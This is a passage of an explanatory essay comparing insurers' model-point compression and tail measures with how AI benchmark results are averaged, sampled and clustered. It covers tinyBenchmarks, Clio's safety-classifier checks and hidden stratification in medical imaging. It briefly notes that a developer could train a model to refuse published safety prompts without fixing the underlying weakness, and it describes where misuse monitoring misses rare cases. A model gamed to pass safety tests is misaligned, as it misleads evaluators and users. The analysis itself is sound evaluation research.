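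Segments protect unusual policies more reliably than weights do, because the program can't merge policies from different segments. Freedman and Reynolds divided their annuities into seven segments based on the company's plans. Nagi and colleagues say that compressing each segment separately generally gives the best fit, and that each can have its own compression ratio. An insurer could compress ordinary policies by 99 percent and those with old guarantees by only 50 percent.

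There is little evidence about how much segments improve accuracy. Dattani and colleagues deliberately left them out for their European portfolio and still got a close fit in new scenarios. But they used 20 standard stress scenarios and a central one, and did not calculate a CTE, so their result doesn't show that an insurer can safely omit segments when a few policies have most of the guarantees.

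### Checking against full runs

An insurer can use its model points to find the worst scenarios and then run every policy through just those. Rosner describes a version of this that uses a sample of policies for the first step. With 100,000 policies, 1,000 scenarios and 2,000 model points, the calculation might go like this:

1. Run the model points through all 1,000 scenarios, which takes 2 million projections.
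2. Select the 400 worst scenarios.
3. Run all 100,000 policies through those 400, which takes 40 million projections.
4. Average the worst 300 results to get CTE 70.

This takes 42 million projections instead of 100 million. The extra 100 scenarios are a buffer in case ranking by model points misplaces some scenarios. For CTE 95, the insurer could run only the 100 worst scenarios and average the worst 50, which would take 12 million projections in total.

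Three companies in the study tried this with a sample of their policies and cut their computing by about half on average. Two had no error. The third had errors of −0.4 percent on one block and −3.8 percent on another, where the sample had found only 65 percent of the worst scenarios. Rosner expects a cluster model would probably choose the scenarios better than a sample does.

The final figure comes from real policies, so the unusual ones count in full in every scenario that the insurer runs. But they may cause a large loss in a scenario that ranks as mild on the model points. Any resulting error makes the final figure too low, because no set of 300 scenarios can have a higher average cost than the worst 300. The US test for individual life insurance doesn't allow a technique to lower the expected reserve, so an insurer would need a buffer large enough to include all of the worst 300.

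Using full runs only to test the small model takes less computation. Freedman and Reynolds suggest running every policy through a few scenarios, chosen from different parts of the tail if that is where the model will matter. Dattani and colleagues add that insurers can use the small model to help pick test scenarios that are well spread out. They recommend a full validation on a regular schedule, such as once a year, with extra checks after events like a merger or a large economic change. Between validations, the insurer can compare the small and full models in a single baseline scenario, although this wouldn't reveal an error that occurs only in a crash.

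Dattani and colleagues also recommend checking that the groups are stable. If an actuary removes one policy and reruns the clustering, ideally only that policy's group should change. They suggest calculating a silhouette score, which compares how well a policy fits its own group with how well it fits the others. An average score over 100,000 policies would hardly change if 50 of them were in the wrong group, so an actuary looking for unusual policies should start with the lowest individual scores.

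An insurer that uses cluster modeling has already run every policy through the calibration scenarios, so it can do another check without new projections. It can compare each policy's cost with the cost based on its model point and list the largest differences. In the earlier example with five annuities, policy E would be at the top of a list ranked by cost per $100 of account, because its guarantee cost $60 and the cost based on its model point was $13. This check can't identify a policy whose guarantee doesn't pay in any of the calibration scenarios.

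## How AI test results are grouped

An evaluator who has run a model on every test item and then averaged the results into a category score can still check the result for each item. An insurer that has run only its model points can't do this for its policies, because it chose representatives first and calculated results only for those.

Grouping results after measurement keeps the mean exact and loses only information about how they vary around it, whereas grouping before measurement can also make the mean wrong. Most AI test scores come from grouping after measurement, but researchers have also developed ways to test only a small selection of items, for the same reason that insurers use model points.

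### Averaging items into a category

Suppose two models take a test of 200 prompts. Model A has a 1 percent chance of failing each prompt. Model B always fails the same two prompts and passes the rest. Both have an expected score of 99 percent.

One run of the test may not distinguish the two models, even if the evaluator publishes every item result. Model B fails exactly two prompts, while Model A has a 27 percent chance of also failing exactly two and a 13 percent chance of failing none. The difference is obvious if the evaluator runs the test 100 times, as in the earlier example of two models that score 99 percent. Model B fails the same two prompts in every run, while Model A has about 200 failures spread over about 127 prompts and probably fails no prompt more than five times.

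Neither model is safer for every purpose. If model A gives a bad answer, the user can ask again and will almost certainly get a good one, while model B will fail again. But someone who wants a harmful answer from model A can keep trying any of the 200 prompts, with a 95 percent chance of at least one failure in 300 attempts. With model B, 198 of the prompts never produce a failure, and the developer knows which two to fix.

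The average also weights every prompt equally, but real users may send some prompts more often than others. If one of model B's two bad prompts makes up 5 percent of real requests, model B fails at least 5 percent of the time. Model A fails 1 percent of the time however often users send each of these prompts.

### How uneven benchmarks are

A model can also be weak on a whole topic within a benchmark. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) measured how evenly performance is spread within a benchmark, using 36 models from five families and 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each model and benchmark, a program sorted the questions into 2 to 20 subdomains, grouping questions for which the model assigned similar probabilities to possible words. It then calculated the model's accuracy in each subdomain and combined the results into a score from 0 to 1, called Harmony.

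Let *w* be a subdomain's share of the questions, *a* the model's accuracy in it, *μ* the overall accuracy and *k* the number of subdomains. Each subdomain gets a value

*p* proportional to *w* × exp(−((*a* − *μ*)/*b*)²)

where *b* depends on how much the accuracies typically vary, and the values of *p* add up to 1. Then

Harmony = −(sum of *p* × log *p*) ÷ log *k*

This is high when the subdomains are about the same size and their accuracies are about equally close to the overall accuracy. It is low when a few subdomains dominate. In ARC-Easy, a science benchmark, biology questions outweigh those on geography, physics, chemistry and environmental science, so a model that is good at biology can get a high score even if it is weak elsewhere.

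Uzunoğlu and colleagues then removed questions that were very similar to others. Accuracy hardly changed on benchmarks with high Harmony but changed significantly on those with low Harmony. Some of this difference is expected, because they removed up to half the questions from the least harmonious benchmarks and as few as 5 percent from the most harmonious.

The average can also stay nearly the same while the results behind it change. During training, two OLMo 2 models' Harmony dipped and then rose steadily, but their accuracy improved only slightly. Larger models were not consistently more even, since Harmony tended to rise with size in the Gemma and OLMo families but fall in the Qwen and Llama families.

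However, Harmony does not reliably reveal a single weak subdomain. The paper gives the example of a model that scores 90 percent in microbiology and 50 percent in plant biology, so its average reflects neither. But if these are the only two subdomains and are equal in size, Harmony is 1, the highest possible, because both accuracies are 20 points from the mean. A model that scores 95 percent in nine equal subdomains and zero in a tenth would have a Harmony of 0.95. An evaluator concerned about the worst subdomain should report its accuracy directly.

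### Averaging repeated runs

Evaluators who run each item several times can estimate its per-input failure probability, the chance that the model fails on any single run of that input. If the runs are independent and each one either passes or fails, averaging an item's results loses almost no information, unlike averaging across items.

Some benchmarks combine runs in another way. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, work with several that use pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For an item with a success probability of *p* on each independent run,

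pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An evaluator could also ask how often all *k* attempts succeed, which is *p*^*k*. The table shows the expected share of the 200 prompts that meet each standard.

| Standard | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 99% | 99% |
| At least one of 10 runs succeeds | almost 100% | 99% |
| All 10 runs succeed | 90% | 99% |

Model A is better for a programmer who can generate ten solutions, test them and keep one that works. Model B is better for a business that needs the same task done correctly every time, unless it is one of the two tasks Model B always fails.

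An evaluator could calculate the whole table from the success rates for each prompt, but using only the 99 percent average would give model A's column for both models. This is Jensen's inequality again. Because pass@*k* is concave in *p*, calculating it from an average success rate can overstate it. The same shortcut can understate the chance that all the runs succeed, which is convex in *p*.

Bowyer and colleagues note that estimating pass@*k* accurately takes many more than *k* runs per item. The cost of these runs is one reason evaluators want to use fewer items.

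### Merging severities into pass or fail

Suppose a grader rates the harm in each response from 1 (none) to 5 (severe), and the evaluator counts anything rated 3 or above as a failure. Three models each answer 100 prompts.

| Model | Ratings | Failure rate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 90 rated 1, 10 rated 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| D | 90 rated 1, 10 rated 5 | 10% | 1.4 |
| E | 60 rated 1, 40 rated 2 | 0% | 1.4 |

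Model D is the most dangerous, but it has the same failure rate as model C and the same average rating as model E. The failure rate doesn't measure how far a response is past the threshold. In the average rating, many slightly harmful responses can count as much as a few severe ones. The evaluator could avoid both problems by reporting the number of responses at each rating.

This is only possible if the grader recorded the ratings. If the grader recorded only pass or fail, publishing the result for every item wouldn't reveal which failures were severe. Someone would have to grade the responses again, assuming the evaluator had saved them.

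### Testing a few representative items

The closest counterpart of a model point in AI testing is a test item that represents many others. In *Anchor Points*, Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023) studied 87 combinations of language models and prompts on six classification benchmarks, and then developed a method for choosing representative items. For many pairs of items, the models that were confident in the right answer to one also tended to be confident in the right answer to the other, so running a new model on both would be largely redundant.

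The method has four steps:

1. Run at least ten existing models, the source models, on every item.
2. For each pair of items, calculate how strongly the source models' confidence in the right answers is correlated.
3. Choose a few items, the anchor points, so that every other item is as strongly correlated as possible with one of them.
4. Run the new model on the anchor points only, and weight each result by the number of items in that anchor's group.

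The score is therefore

score = (1/*N*) × sum of (group size × model's confidence in the right answer on the anchor)

where *N* is the number of items in the benchmark. The group size does the same job as a model point's scale factor. The source models correspond to calibration scenarios in cluster modeling, since in both methods the members of a group are those that gave similar results in an earlier, cheaper set of runs. But an actuary can make a calibration scenario as harsh as necessary, while an evaluator has to use whatever models already exist.

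Vivek and colleagues used 30 anchor points from a sentiment benchmark of 872 items to predict one model's answers to the other 842. They predicted 92 percent correctly, which leaves about 67 wrong. They wanted to give developers quick feedback, and stress that they don't aim to replace large benchmarks.

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to benchmarks that score answers as right or wrong, or on a scale from 0 to 1. They used 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions to estimate models' accuracy on the full set, with an average error of just under 2 percentage points. One version of their method groups questions by which previously tested models got them right. They warn that such patterns can be spurious, for example when the model being tested specializes in one field.

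Another version uses item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams such as the SAT. It assumes that the chance of a right answer is

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*α* · *θ* + *β*))

where *θ* describes the model's abilities, *α* the abilities that the item requires, and *β* how hard the item is. The evaluator estimates *α* and *β* from the source models' results, and *θ* from the new model's answers to the selected items. The formula then gives a predicted chance of success on every item that the new model didn't take.

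Grouping test items by right and wrong answers can badly misestimate rare failures. Suppose every source model passes the same 600 items in a benchmark of 1,000. These items have identical records, so the program puts them in one group and picks one item, the anchor, to represent them all. If a new model fails six of the 600, the anchor has a 99 percent chance of being an item the model passes, which gives an estimate of zero failures for the group. It has a 1 percent chance of being one of the six, which gives an estimate of 600. The estimate averaged over all possible anchors is six, which is correct, but the estimate from any one anchor is badly wrong.

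An average error of 2 points also matters much more in some tests than in others. It makes little difference to a score of 70 percent on general knowledge, but if a model gives dangerous answers to 1 percent of prompts, the error is twice the rate that the evaluator wants to measure.

### When a few items give the wrong answer

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt tested 11 of these methods in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). They used 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one test, they picked the source models at random, so the new models were similar to them. In the other, the source models were the weakest half and the new models were the strongest 30 percent. Each method could use only 50 items per new model. The table shows the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

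| Method | Similar models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 |
| tinyBenchmarks, best version | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The regression methods learn from the source models how results on the selected items relate to the full score. They do well when the new model resembles the source models. When the new model is stronger than the source models, their error is almost three times that of a plain random sample. Evaluators often face this situation because they mostly want to test models that are better than existing ones. An insurer has a similar problem when markets move far outside its calibration scenarios.

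AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) was the only method that beat the random sample on average in both tests. It uses the source models to predict how much easier or harder the untested items are for the new model than the tested ones, then adjusts the sample's average by that difference. If the predictions are useless, the method does about as well as a random sample. With stronger models, it reduced the error by only about 13 percent on average.

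Testing 100 random items instead of 50 reduced the error for stronger models to 3.1 points, less than any method achieved with 50. When the models were similar, the larger sample had an average error of 3.3 points, while three of the methods averaged 3.0 or less with 50 items. These averages don't support Zhang and colleagues' claim that doubling the random sample also beats every method when the models are similar.

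Bowyer and colleagues improved the predictions by choosing items that are informative about the full score but not redundant with each other, and by including pairs of items in the regression. Their method had smaller errors than earlier ones when there were enough source models.

Random samples have their own weakness. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, found on 70 benchmarks that most random subsets give small errors but a few give much larger ones. Language models tend to fail the same items, so a subset that happens to be too easy is too easy for nearly all of them. The typical size of this shared error is

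*c* × *σ* × √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*M*)

where *c* depends on the size of the subset, *σ* is the standard deviation of one model's item scores, *ρ* is the average correlation between models and *M* is the number of models. Take 100 items from a benchmark of 1,000, and 100 models that each score 80 percent. If the models' results were unrelated, the shared error would typically be about 0.4 points. With a correlation of 0.3, it is about 2.1 points, and adding more models barely reduces it. Insurers can't diversify away a market crash for the same reason.

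An error shared by all the models hardly affects their ranking, because their scores all move up or down together. It is a bigger problem for someone who needs to know whether a model's failure rate is below a safety limit.

Ling and colleagues' method, BestRand, draws many random subsets of test items and keeps the one on which a few cheap models score closest to their average over a larger pool of items. With a tenth of the items from ten benchmarks for AI agents, its average error was 4.8 points, compared with 5.5 for ordinary random samples, 6.0 for tinyBenchmarks and 7.8 for Anchor Points. BestRand is less likely to produce an unusually easy or hard subset, but it does nothing specific to keep an item that all the cheap models pass.

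Some researchers skip whole benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on others, and studies when these predictions are reliable. The results then omit any failure that only the skipped benchmark would have triggered.

### Clustering real conversations

A company can also group the conversations people have with its model in real use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built a system called Clio to do this without having staff read the conversations. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain that a language model first summarizes each conversation in a sample. The system converts the summaries into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and uses K-means to group similar ones. A language model then reads some of the summaries in each cluster, writes a title and description for it, and arranges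 the clusters into broader categories.

Clio groups conversations after measuring them, because it first summarizes each conversation in the sample. But it bases each group's description on only some of the group's conversations, so an unusual conversation may have no influence on the description. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right high-level category. This is good evidence that Clio groups common topics correctly, but it doesn't show whether Clio would reveal one very unusual conversation.

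Clio also discards clusters that have too few conversations or too few users. Anthropic set these minimums so that Clio doesn't accidentally expose rare topics, which might identify a person. They remove small clusters, whether harmless or alarming. Anthropic doesn't apply them when it uses Clio to look for misuse, and a small number of authorized staff can trace those results to individual accounts. Even so, Tamkin and colleagues write that Clio isn't useful for finding "rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns", such as a single case of extreme misuse.

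Grouping can also reveal problems that nobody would notice in single conversations. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues also used clusters to check Anthropic's safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. A language model rated how likely each conversation was to involve concerning behavior, from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and clusters where the two figures didn't match revealed mistakes. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.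 If the classifiers missed only one dangerous conversation in a large cluster, neither figure would change much.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to some outside researchers. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit evaluator METR each studied about 250,000 conversations. They saw only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic acknowledges that misleading categories are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations behind them. Outside researchers therefore can't see the individual results, even though the system has examined every conversation in the sample.

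Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes further ways in which the clusters can mislead:

- Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish, so one published cluster can contain several different activities.
- Descriptions tend to emphasize the most concerning conversations, so a cluster can sound worse than its typical member.
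- About 3 percent of conversations in an earlier check didn't clearly fit their cluster's description.
- Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster's size is not a reliable measure of how common a behavior is.

The clusters tend to emphasize concerning conversations, whereas in an average, many ordinary results outweigh a few bad ones. This emphasis can help someone looking for problems, but it makes the clusters unsuitable for estimating how often problems occur. To estimate frequency, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the clusters to understand what each category contains.

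A reader can sometimes work out what the minimums have removed when the categories are fixed. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70 percent show low frustration and 29 percent medium. The remaining conversation must be in the high category, even though the published results omit it. This doesn't work if Anthropic has merged a small cluster into a larger one, because the percentages still add up to 100. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future studies to protect privacy, which will also make it harder for outside researchers to see rare behavior.

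## What category averages have hidden in measured cases

Finding out what an average has hidden requires the results behind it, and in a few studies researchers had both. Many of the failures they found were common and fairly mild. The average hid them because improvements elsewhere offset them or because it also covered many other results. The clearest case of a dangerous failure comes from medical imaging.

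### Upgrades that raise the average

Companies that build products on a commercial language model must switch to a newer version when the developer retires the old one. They typically decide by comparing average benchmark scores. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) examined the results behind such averages for three OpenAI models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol). In July and August 2026, they ran each model 50 times on each of 900 items. The items were 500 graduate-level questions from the SuperGPQA benchmark, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, and 300 prompts from IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions.

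Fifty runs give a fairly good estimate of a model's success rate on an item. Xu and Wu counted a change in this rate as reliable only if it was at least 20 percentage points and passed a statistical test. For each item, Fisher's exact test gives a *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both models had the same success rate. The *p*-value is about 0.1 percent for a fall from 45 right answers to 30, and about 5 percent for a fall from 40 to 30.

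A *p*-value of 5 percent is too weak when there are hundreds of items. If two identical models took 500 items, up to 25 would be expected to pass at that level by chance. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the *m* items from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and finds the highest rank *k* for which

*p*-value ≤ 5% × *k*/*m*

It accepts the first *k* items, which is meant to keep false alarms to 5 percent of the accepted changes, on average. For SuperGPQA, the cutoff for the first upgrade was about 0.7 percent, so the fall from 45 to 30 would meet it but the fall from 40 to 30 would not.

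As a further check, Xu and Wu shuffled each item's 100 results between the two models and repeated the whole procedure, 1,000 times for each comparison. In at least 95 percent of the shuffles, the procedure found no reliable changes.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
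| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

All three averages rose from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but 56 of the 900 items got reliably worse while 92 got better. The improvements offset the declines in the averages, just as profitable contracts offset loss-making ones when an insurer reports them as one group. A company whose product depends on tasks like those 56 would be worse off after the upgrade.

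These failures affected between one item in 20 and one in 12, so they were not rare. Each was a wrong answer to an exam question or a missed instruction, which is not severe, at least in terms of harm. Three of the six declines on Omni-MATH were smaller than 25 points.

How much a decline matters can also depend on the user. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that ignores some differences in formatting. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 points and the loose score by 0.04. Software that parses the model's output might fail on the new version, while a person reading it might not notice the change.

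The shares in the table are probably higher than they would be for most benchmarks. Xu and Wu looked for benchmarks with many items that at least one model sometimes passed and sometimes failed, because an item that every model always passes can't show a change. Several popular benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, had too few such items to qualify.

Publishing every item's result from a single run would have been a poor substitute for the 50 runs. Xu and Wu picked one run per model at random and looked for items that went from right to wrong. Across all their comparisons, including a direct upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, they found 175 such changes. Only 87 were on items that had reliably got worse, and eight were on items that had reliably improved. The other 115 of the 202 reliable declines did not show up in the single runs.

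### One behavior out of nine

An average can also hide a large decline even when no gains offset it. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models talk to people who are lonely, grieving or facing some other difficulty. A language model played the user in three-turn conversations, and an AI judge rated the responses from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions. One was advice restraint, which means not rushing to give advice when the user wants to be heard.

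Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, advice restraint fell by 2.44 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.67 to 3.17), while the average of the nine dimensions fell by only 0.32. Huang and colleagues compared 26 pairs of successive models, and the next largest fall in advice restraint was 0.47.

The average moved so little mainly because it divides a change in any one dimension by nine. The fall of 2.44 on one dimension lowered it by only 0.27 on its own, and with 50 dimensions would have lowered it by 0.05. The paper says that gains on other dimensions, such as 0.56 in recalling what the user had said earlier, partly offset the fall. But the average fell by slightly more than 0.27, so the other eight dimensions must have fallen slightly on balance.

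The direction of the change is better established than its size. Huang and colleagues relied mainly on one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the ratings agreed only weakly with people's own ratings of real support conversations. But in a separate count of phrases, GPT-5 gave unrequested advice about 1.9 times as often as GPT-4.1.

GPT-5 could still refrain from advising when asked. An instruction to listen and advise only if the user wanted it raised its score by 3.46 points, to above GPT-4.1's usual level. Scores from two other AI judges also improved clearly, but by less than half as much. A later model, GPT-5.4, regained 1.71 points without the instruction.

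The problem can't have been rare in these tests. A score can fall by at most 9 points, so a mean fall of 2.44 across 26 scenarios means that at least eight got worse. Whether the problem was severe is unclear, because the study did not measure harm to users, though unwanted advice may upset someone who is grieving. The nine separate scores would have been enough to find this decline, without the result for every conversation.

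### Average and worst-case harm in SHARP

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, did try to measure harm, using the same tail measure that insurers use. Eleven models each answered 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three AI judges rated every answer, and the researchers combined the ratings into four scores from 0 to 1, for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. If *h* is one of these scores, the loss for an answer is

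*L* = sum over the four scores of −log(1 − *h* + 0.000001)

The tiny constant keeps the loss finite when a score is 1. For each model, Abhishek and colleagues calculated the mean loss and the CVaR at 95 percent (CTE 95), which here is the average loss over the worst 5 percent of prompts (about 45). Two models had nearly the same mean loss, but their order reversed on CVaR. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets.

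| Model | Mean loss | CVaR at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 (0.387–0.516) | 3.782 (3.301–4.247) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 (0.402–0.524) | 3.499 (3.152–3.831) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet looks slightly safer on average and slightly riskier in the worst cases. But the intervals overlap on both measures, so the change in order could easily be chance. The paper's example of a "decision flip" is a different pair, GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek Chat, which rank seventh and eighth on both measures.

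The models rank in the same order by mean loss as by CVaR, except for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Compared with the safest model, the riskiest has about five times the CVaR and about 14 times the mean loss. This is weak support for the paper's claim that averages miss the worst behavior, because the models that did badly on average in this test also did badly in the tail.

The scoring may also distort the tail. A score of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the loss and a score of 0.9 adds 2.3, but a score of 1 adds 13.8. That last figure depends only on the constant in the formula, and would be 6.9 if the constant were 0.001. A model's CVaR could therefore depend heavily on a few ratings at the top of the scale. The four scores also tend to rise together, so the formula may count one fault several times.

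Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest. The ranking changed little when Abhishek and colleagues left out any one judge, but they didn't check the ratings against human ones. Each model answered each prompt only once, so some of its 45 worst answers were probably worse than it would usually give to those prompts, and its CVaR is probably too high.

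The failures in SHARP's tail come closer to being both rare and severe than those in the two previous studies. But one prompt in 20 is not very rare, especially in a test that deliberately uses sensitive subjects, and Abhishek and colleagues say their scores are not calibrated to real-world harm.

### Hidden groups in medical images

Medical imaging researchers had already found more dangerous failures hidden by a good average. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for datasets in which one label covers several groups of cases. A model can do well on the label overall but badly on one of the groups.

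Their most worrying example was a system for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the system gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the condition than to a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Collapsed-lung cases | AUC |
|---|---|
| All cases | 0.87 |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 |

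A chest drain is a common treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80 percent of the cases in the test already had one. The system apparently used the drain as a clue and was therefore much worse at detecting a collapsed lung in untreated patients, whose condition can be life-threatening. Untreated patients made up a fifth of the cases, so the failures were severe but not especially rare.

A second system found 98.1 percent of hip fractures but only 90 percent of subtle ones. Subtle fractures were 6 percent of all fractures in the test and about a third of those the system missed. This failure is closer to being both rare and severe, although the result comes from only 38 cases. In a third dataset, the AUC for bone and joint X-rays was 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is rarely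 an important or unexpected finding. The disease was also the largest group of abnormal cases, so this hidden failure was neither rare nor, in their view, severe.

A radiologist discovered the chest-drain problem by looking through the system's mistakes. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether K-means could find it automatically by grouping X-rays that the system represented in similar ways. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the X-rays in the group with many errors, compared with 84 percent in the group with few errors. Grouping results after measurement can therefore help reveal a hidden failure, though the same method did not separate the important groups in the bone and joint X-rays.

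Six years later, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with the usual one of grouping patients by recorded details such as age and sex. A program sorted images into 15 groups using both their content and the classifier's prediction. On chest X-rays, the classifier was less than 60 percent accurate in some of these groups and near 90 percent in most. Grouping by recorded details revealed no group with accuracy that low.

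On skin lesions, the program found a group of 738 images in which the classifier was right only 5 percent of the time. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so even if the classifier missed all of them, more than 680 of its roughly 700 errors must have been false alarms. These failures were rare, since the group made up about 1 percent of the test images, but most were less dangerous than a missed cancer. The classifier's accuracy on this group may be so low partly because the program used the classifier's predictions to form the groups, which would tend to put false alarms together.

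The right groups are still hard to find. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the details hospitals record often don't match the failures that matter to patients. Clustering can also miss the right groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that developers train networks to ignore irrelevant variation between images, so a network's internal representation may not contain the difference that causes the errors.

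Recorded details can also overlap. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a study of breast X-rays, accounted for these overlaps. It found that missed findings were more likely when there was architectural distortion, an abnormal pattern in the breast tissue, but it found no significant link with race or breast density.

Language models may have similar gaps on uncommon subjects. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which open-source models failed to identify about 60 percent of rare diseases even when the prompt included the patient's signs and symptoms. Many of these diseases are serious, but a medical benchmark made up mostly of common conditions would barely reflect the failures.

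### The case for publishing every result

Outsiders can look for such gaps only if they can see the individual results. Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers publish every recorded result for every test item, along with information about the item. They also want benchmark designers to label features of each item that might affect performance, so that others can break down the results by feature.

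One of their examples is an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that knew only the overall result might have replaced its radiologists with the system, but the missed cancers are a reason to use both.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* presents an archive called OpenEval as evidence that publishing results for individual test items is practical. The archive holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items, all in the same format.

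The archive has already revealed a problem with the part of the bAbI benchmark that is supposed to measure simple deduction. A typical item states that sheep are afraid of mice and that Jessica is a sheep, then asks what Jessica is afraid of. The researchers grouped 1,000 of these items by which models got them right. One group consisted entirely of items with the answer "sheep", and almost all the items in another had the answer "wolf". The animal in the answer wouldn't matter if the test measured only deduction, so the scores partly reflected which animals a model tended to name.

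Item results can also expose faulty questions. The researchers correlated models' scores on each item with their scores on the rest of the benchmark. On a good item, stronger models do better. A correlation near or below zero suggests that the question is ambiguous, has the wrong answer marked as correct, or tests something else.

Saved results become more valuable once a developer retires a model. Five older Claude models were no longer available, so Huang and colleagues could not use them as judges. Xu and Wu published all 135,000 responses from their study, so other researchers can score them under different rules without running the models again.

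### Objections to publishing item results

Published test items are more likely to end up in training data, and a model trained on the answers can score high without having the ability being tested. The OpenEval paper argues that a public list also helps developers remove test items from their training data. It suggests keeping some items private, giving access only to registered researchers, or publishing items after a delay fixed in advance. If a model did much better on the public items than on equally difficult private ones, it was probably trained on the public ones.

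These safeguards are reasonable for developers who want to avoid contamination, but they do little to stop those who don't. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well they work. The risk is greater for safety tests, because a developer could train a model to refuse the published prompts without fixing the weakness behind them. An evaluator could instead publish the score for each numbered item without its text. Readers would learn that the same two prompts failed in every run, but not what they had in common.

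Privacy is a narrower problem. Burnell and colleagues think researchers could publish most results, though they accept that some must stay private. Questions written for a benchmark rarely contain personal information, but patient records and real conversations often do. Restricting access to such data can help, but the OpenEval paper notes that registering researchers does not remove legal limits on sharing. Removing unusual cases to protect people's identities, as Anthropic does with small clusters of conversations, can also remove the rare failures.

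Detailed results can mislead when a group is small. In Xu and Wu's data, the average score on military science fell by 27.5 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, then rose by 16 points with GPT-5.6 Sol. That average covered only four questions. Each model answered each question 50 times, so the fall on those four is probably real, but two questions could account for all of it. To find out whether GPT-5.5 was worse at military science in general, an evaluator would need more questions rather than more runs of the same four.

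Publishers can at least show this uncertainty by giving the number of items in each group. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends reporting confidence intervals for each group as well. Averaging all the groups together would avoid the noisy figure for military science, but would leave readers with no information about that subject.

The last objection is that anyone who searches enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance. Burnell and colleagues recommend choosing the features to examine in advance where possible, and correcting for the number of comparisons, as Xu and Wu did. A researcher who finds an unexpected pattern can also test it on new items.

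These precautions make it harder to detect small changes. Xu and Wu's method left 375 of 2,700 item comparisons inconclusive, and it ignores any change of less than 20 points. That threshold is sensible for exam questions, but if a model gave no dangerous answers to a prompt in 50 runs and its successor gave two, the method would classify the two models as practically equivalent on that prompt.

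## Severe failures too rare for a test set to show

If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator who runs the prompt 50 times has a 99.5 percent chance of seeing only safe answers. If all 50 answers are safe, publishing every result wouldn't reveal the problem.

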